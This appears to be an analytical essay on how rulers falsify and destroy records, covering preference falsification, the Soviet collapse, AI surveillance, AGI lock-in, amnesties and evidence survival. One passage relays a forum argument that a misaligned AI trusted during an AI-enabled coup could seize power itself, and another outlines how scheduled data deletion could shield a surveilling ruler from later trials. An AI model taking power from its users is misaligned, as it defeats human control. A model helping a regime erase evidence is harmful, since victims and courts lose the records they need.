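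However, Kuran's 1989 model takes private opinions as given. If a ruler controls what people learn for long enough, those opinions may change. Living Economics, which summarizes Kuran's work, gives the example of people who may never think that a caste system offends equality because they have never heard the idea. A generation that knows only the official history might have no hidden opposition to reveal. This is the best argument that controlling records makes rule permanent, though it applies better to distant events than to hardship people experience themselves.

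### The Soviet collapse

The Soviet Union fell in 1991 after decades of retouched photographs, false histories and suppressed statistics. Polish families remembered Katyn, and books that the Comintern had sent abroad preserved the faces of purged officials. Soviet leaders themselves released documents that contradicted the official history.

Falsification did not make Soviet rule permanent, but one country's history cannot show how much sooner the government might have fallen without it. Memory also has limits, because relatives die and some Soviet families had destroyed their own photographs.

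Known cases probably make governments that control records look less durable than they are, because historians know most about falsification where a government has fallen and its archives have opened. Nobody can examine the files of North Korea, which one family has ruled since 1948, in the same way. Kuran also warns that after a revolution, people see signs of it everywhere in the preceding years and wrongly conclude that it was inevitable.

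### AI surveillance and lock-in

AI might let a ruler keep accurate records for himself while the public sees false ones. In an interview with Persuasion, Kuran said revolutions would surprise no one if people's preferences were "written on their foreheads". Cameras, location data and software that reads private messages could reveal many of those preferences to the ruler.

Gehlbach and colleagues assume that ruler and opposition are equally ignorant, but extending their example shows what private knowledge might be worth. In the moderately repressive country, a ruler who gambles has an expected payoff of 0.57, on a scale where holding power at no cost is worth 1. If he alone knew whether he was popular, he could do nothing when popular and mobilize when not, which would raise his expected payoff to 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.5, or about 0.79. In the protest of ten people, a ruler who knew each person's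 threshold could arrest the first protester or buy off the second.

Real surveillance would be less informative. People who know that software reads their messages will pretend in their messages too, and many could not say whether they would join a crowd of a thousand. East Germany's government fell despite the Stasi's huge network of informers. *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* (Bleiker, 1993) quotes a Stasi member who said its staff had feared the people more than the people had reason to fear them. Better information does not help a ruler who lacks the force to act on it or is unwilling to use that force.

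Accurate private records are also evidence that someone may later leak or capture. Governing mostly requires recent data, so a ruler can reduce this risk by deleting records once he has used them, which removes the old files a trial would need. If he used AI surveillance and deleted the data on a strict schedule, he could stay well informed and still leave very little evidence for a later court.

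In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals, and to run institutions that pursue them, for millions of years or longer. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all the mental work that people do. Computers can copy digital information exactly and correct errors in it, and AI systems need not age or die, which would remove the usual problem of succession. Such an institution would also need enough power to defend itself against outside threats.

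No state has yet been run in this way, so the argument is only about what is feasible. Control of records plays a fairly small part in it, because sufficiently powerful and loyal AI systems could hold down a population even if it knew the whole truth. But such systems would also replace many of the kind of officials who have leaked orders, kept forbidden files or refused to burn them. Work on AI-enabled coups raises a similar concern, that a small group could seize power without the soldiers and civil servants whose cooperation it would otherwise need.

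A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong forum post, objects that a group using AI to seize power might lose it to the AI. The group would have to trust the AI during the coup and could not easily use people to control it, so a misaligned AI (one with goals its users did not intend) could take over instead. Also, if the same AI systems collected, summarized and stored all of a ruler's information, he could check their reports no more easily than Mao could check harvest reports.

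### How fear of trial can keep a ruler in office

Surviving evidence of a ruler's crimes can make him fight harder to stay in power. Suppose he values keeping power at 10, a safe retirement at 6 and prison at 0. If he fights, he has an even chance of winning and otherwise goes to prison, so fighting is worth 5. If he resigns with a 10 per cent chance of prison, resigning is worth 5.4, so he resigns. If surviving files raise that chance to 50 per cent, resigning is worth only 3, so he fights.

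An amnesty would reduce a ruler's fear of giving up power, but his successors could break their promise once he had done so. Nalepa (2010) asks in *Captured Commitments* why communist leaders in several countries still offered free elections in 1989 in return for such promises. According to New Books Network's *Monika Nalepa on Transitional Justice in Post-Communist Europe*, she argues that the old regimes had infiltrated the opposition with collaborators. Opposition leaders who opened the files would expose some of their own colleagues, so they had a reason to keep the promise.

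This insurance works only while the files exist and stay closed. An outgoing government that burns them destroys evidence against itself but also gives up its hold over the opposition.

Other scholars doubted that fear of punishment mattered as much in communist countries as in military dictatorships, because single-party governments, unlike departing juntas, could not threaten force. In *Skeletons in the Closet* (2010), Nalepa replies that this fear clearly affected both sides when they negotiated the transition at the roundtable talks. Infiltration probably does not fully explain what happened later. In *Determinants of Post-Communist Transitional Justice*, Stan (2014) shows that post-communist countries differed widely in the transitional justice methods they chose, when they adopted them and how far they got.

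A negotiated exit can postpone accountability for a long time. Pettai and Pettai write in *Transitional Justice and Memory* that where former rulers stay active in politics, supporters of accountability may need several elections to regain power. The evidence has to last until then, and politicians can still be blackmailed in the meantime. Ang and Nalepa find that the potential for blackmail is greater when a politician's views are closer to those of the old elite, presumably because he gives up less by making concessions.

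If the alternative is civil war, an amnesty may well be worth accepting, and negotiators can grant one without letting anyone destroy records. They can promise not to prosecute, or agree to close an archive for a fixed period. Brazil's amnesty blocked trials, but the country's truth commission could still use millions of documents. Burning the files would also have taken away evidence that families need to search for missing relatives and claim compensation.

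### Signs that evidence is becoming unrecoverable

The signs below concern only how much a later government could recover, because a ruler's fall depends on much besides records. They are drawn from the cases above, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Sign | Recoverable if | Lost if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of independent copies | Holders in at least two countries outside the ruler's control each have a complete copy | The ruler could reach every copy and has destroyed them all |
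| Whether outsiders can check a key figure | A second measurement exists, or the original forms survive | Nobody else measured it and the forms have gone |
| Whether the system logs deletions | A log that administrators cannot edit lists each deletion, and a backup holds the content | Staff deleted entries without a trace and no backup survives |
| Whether private counting is a crime | People abroad or in hiding keep counting and save their notes | Nobody counted at the time, and the witnesses have died |
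| Whether citizens hold proof of status | People have signed certificates, or other offices recorded the same facts | The erased database entry was the only proof |

The number of copies of a record matters less than who can give orders to their holders. Even a log without a backup helps investigators identify which records to look for elsewhere.

A ban on private surveys and counts deserves the earliest attention because it starts causing permanent losses immediately, even if every existing archive is intact. Nobody can later recover the answers to a survey that was never conducted. Russia's withheld birth figures, by contrast, can probably be recovered as long as local offices keep the birth entries.
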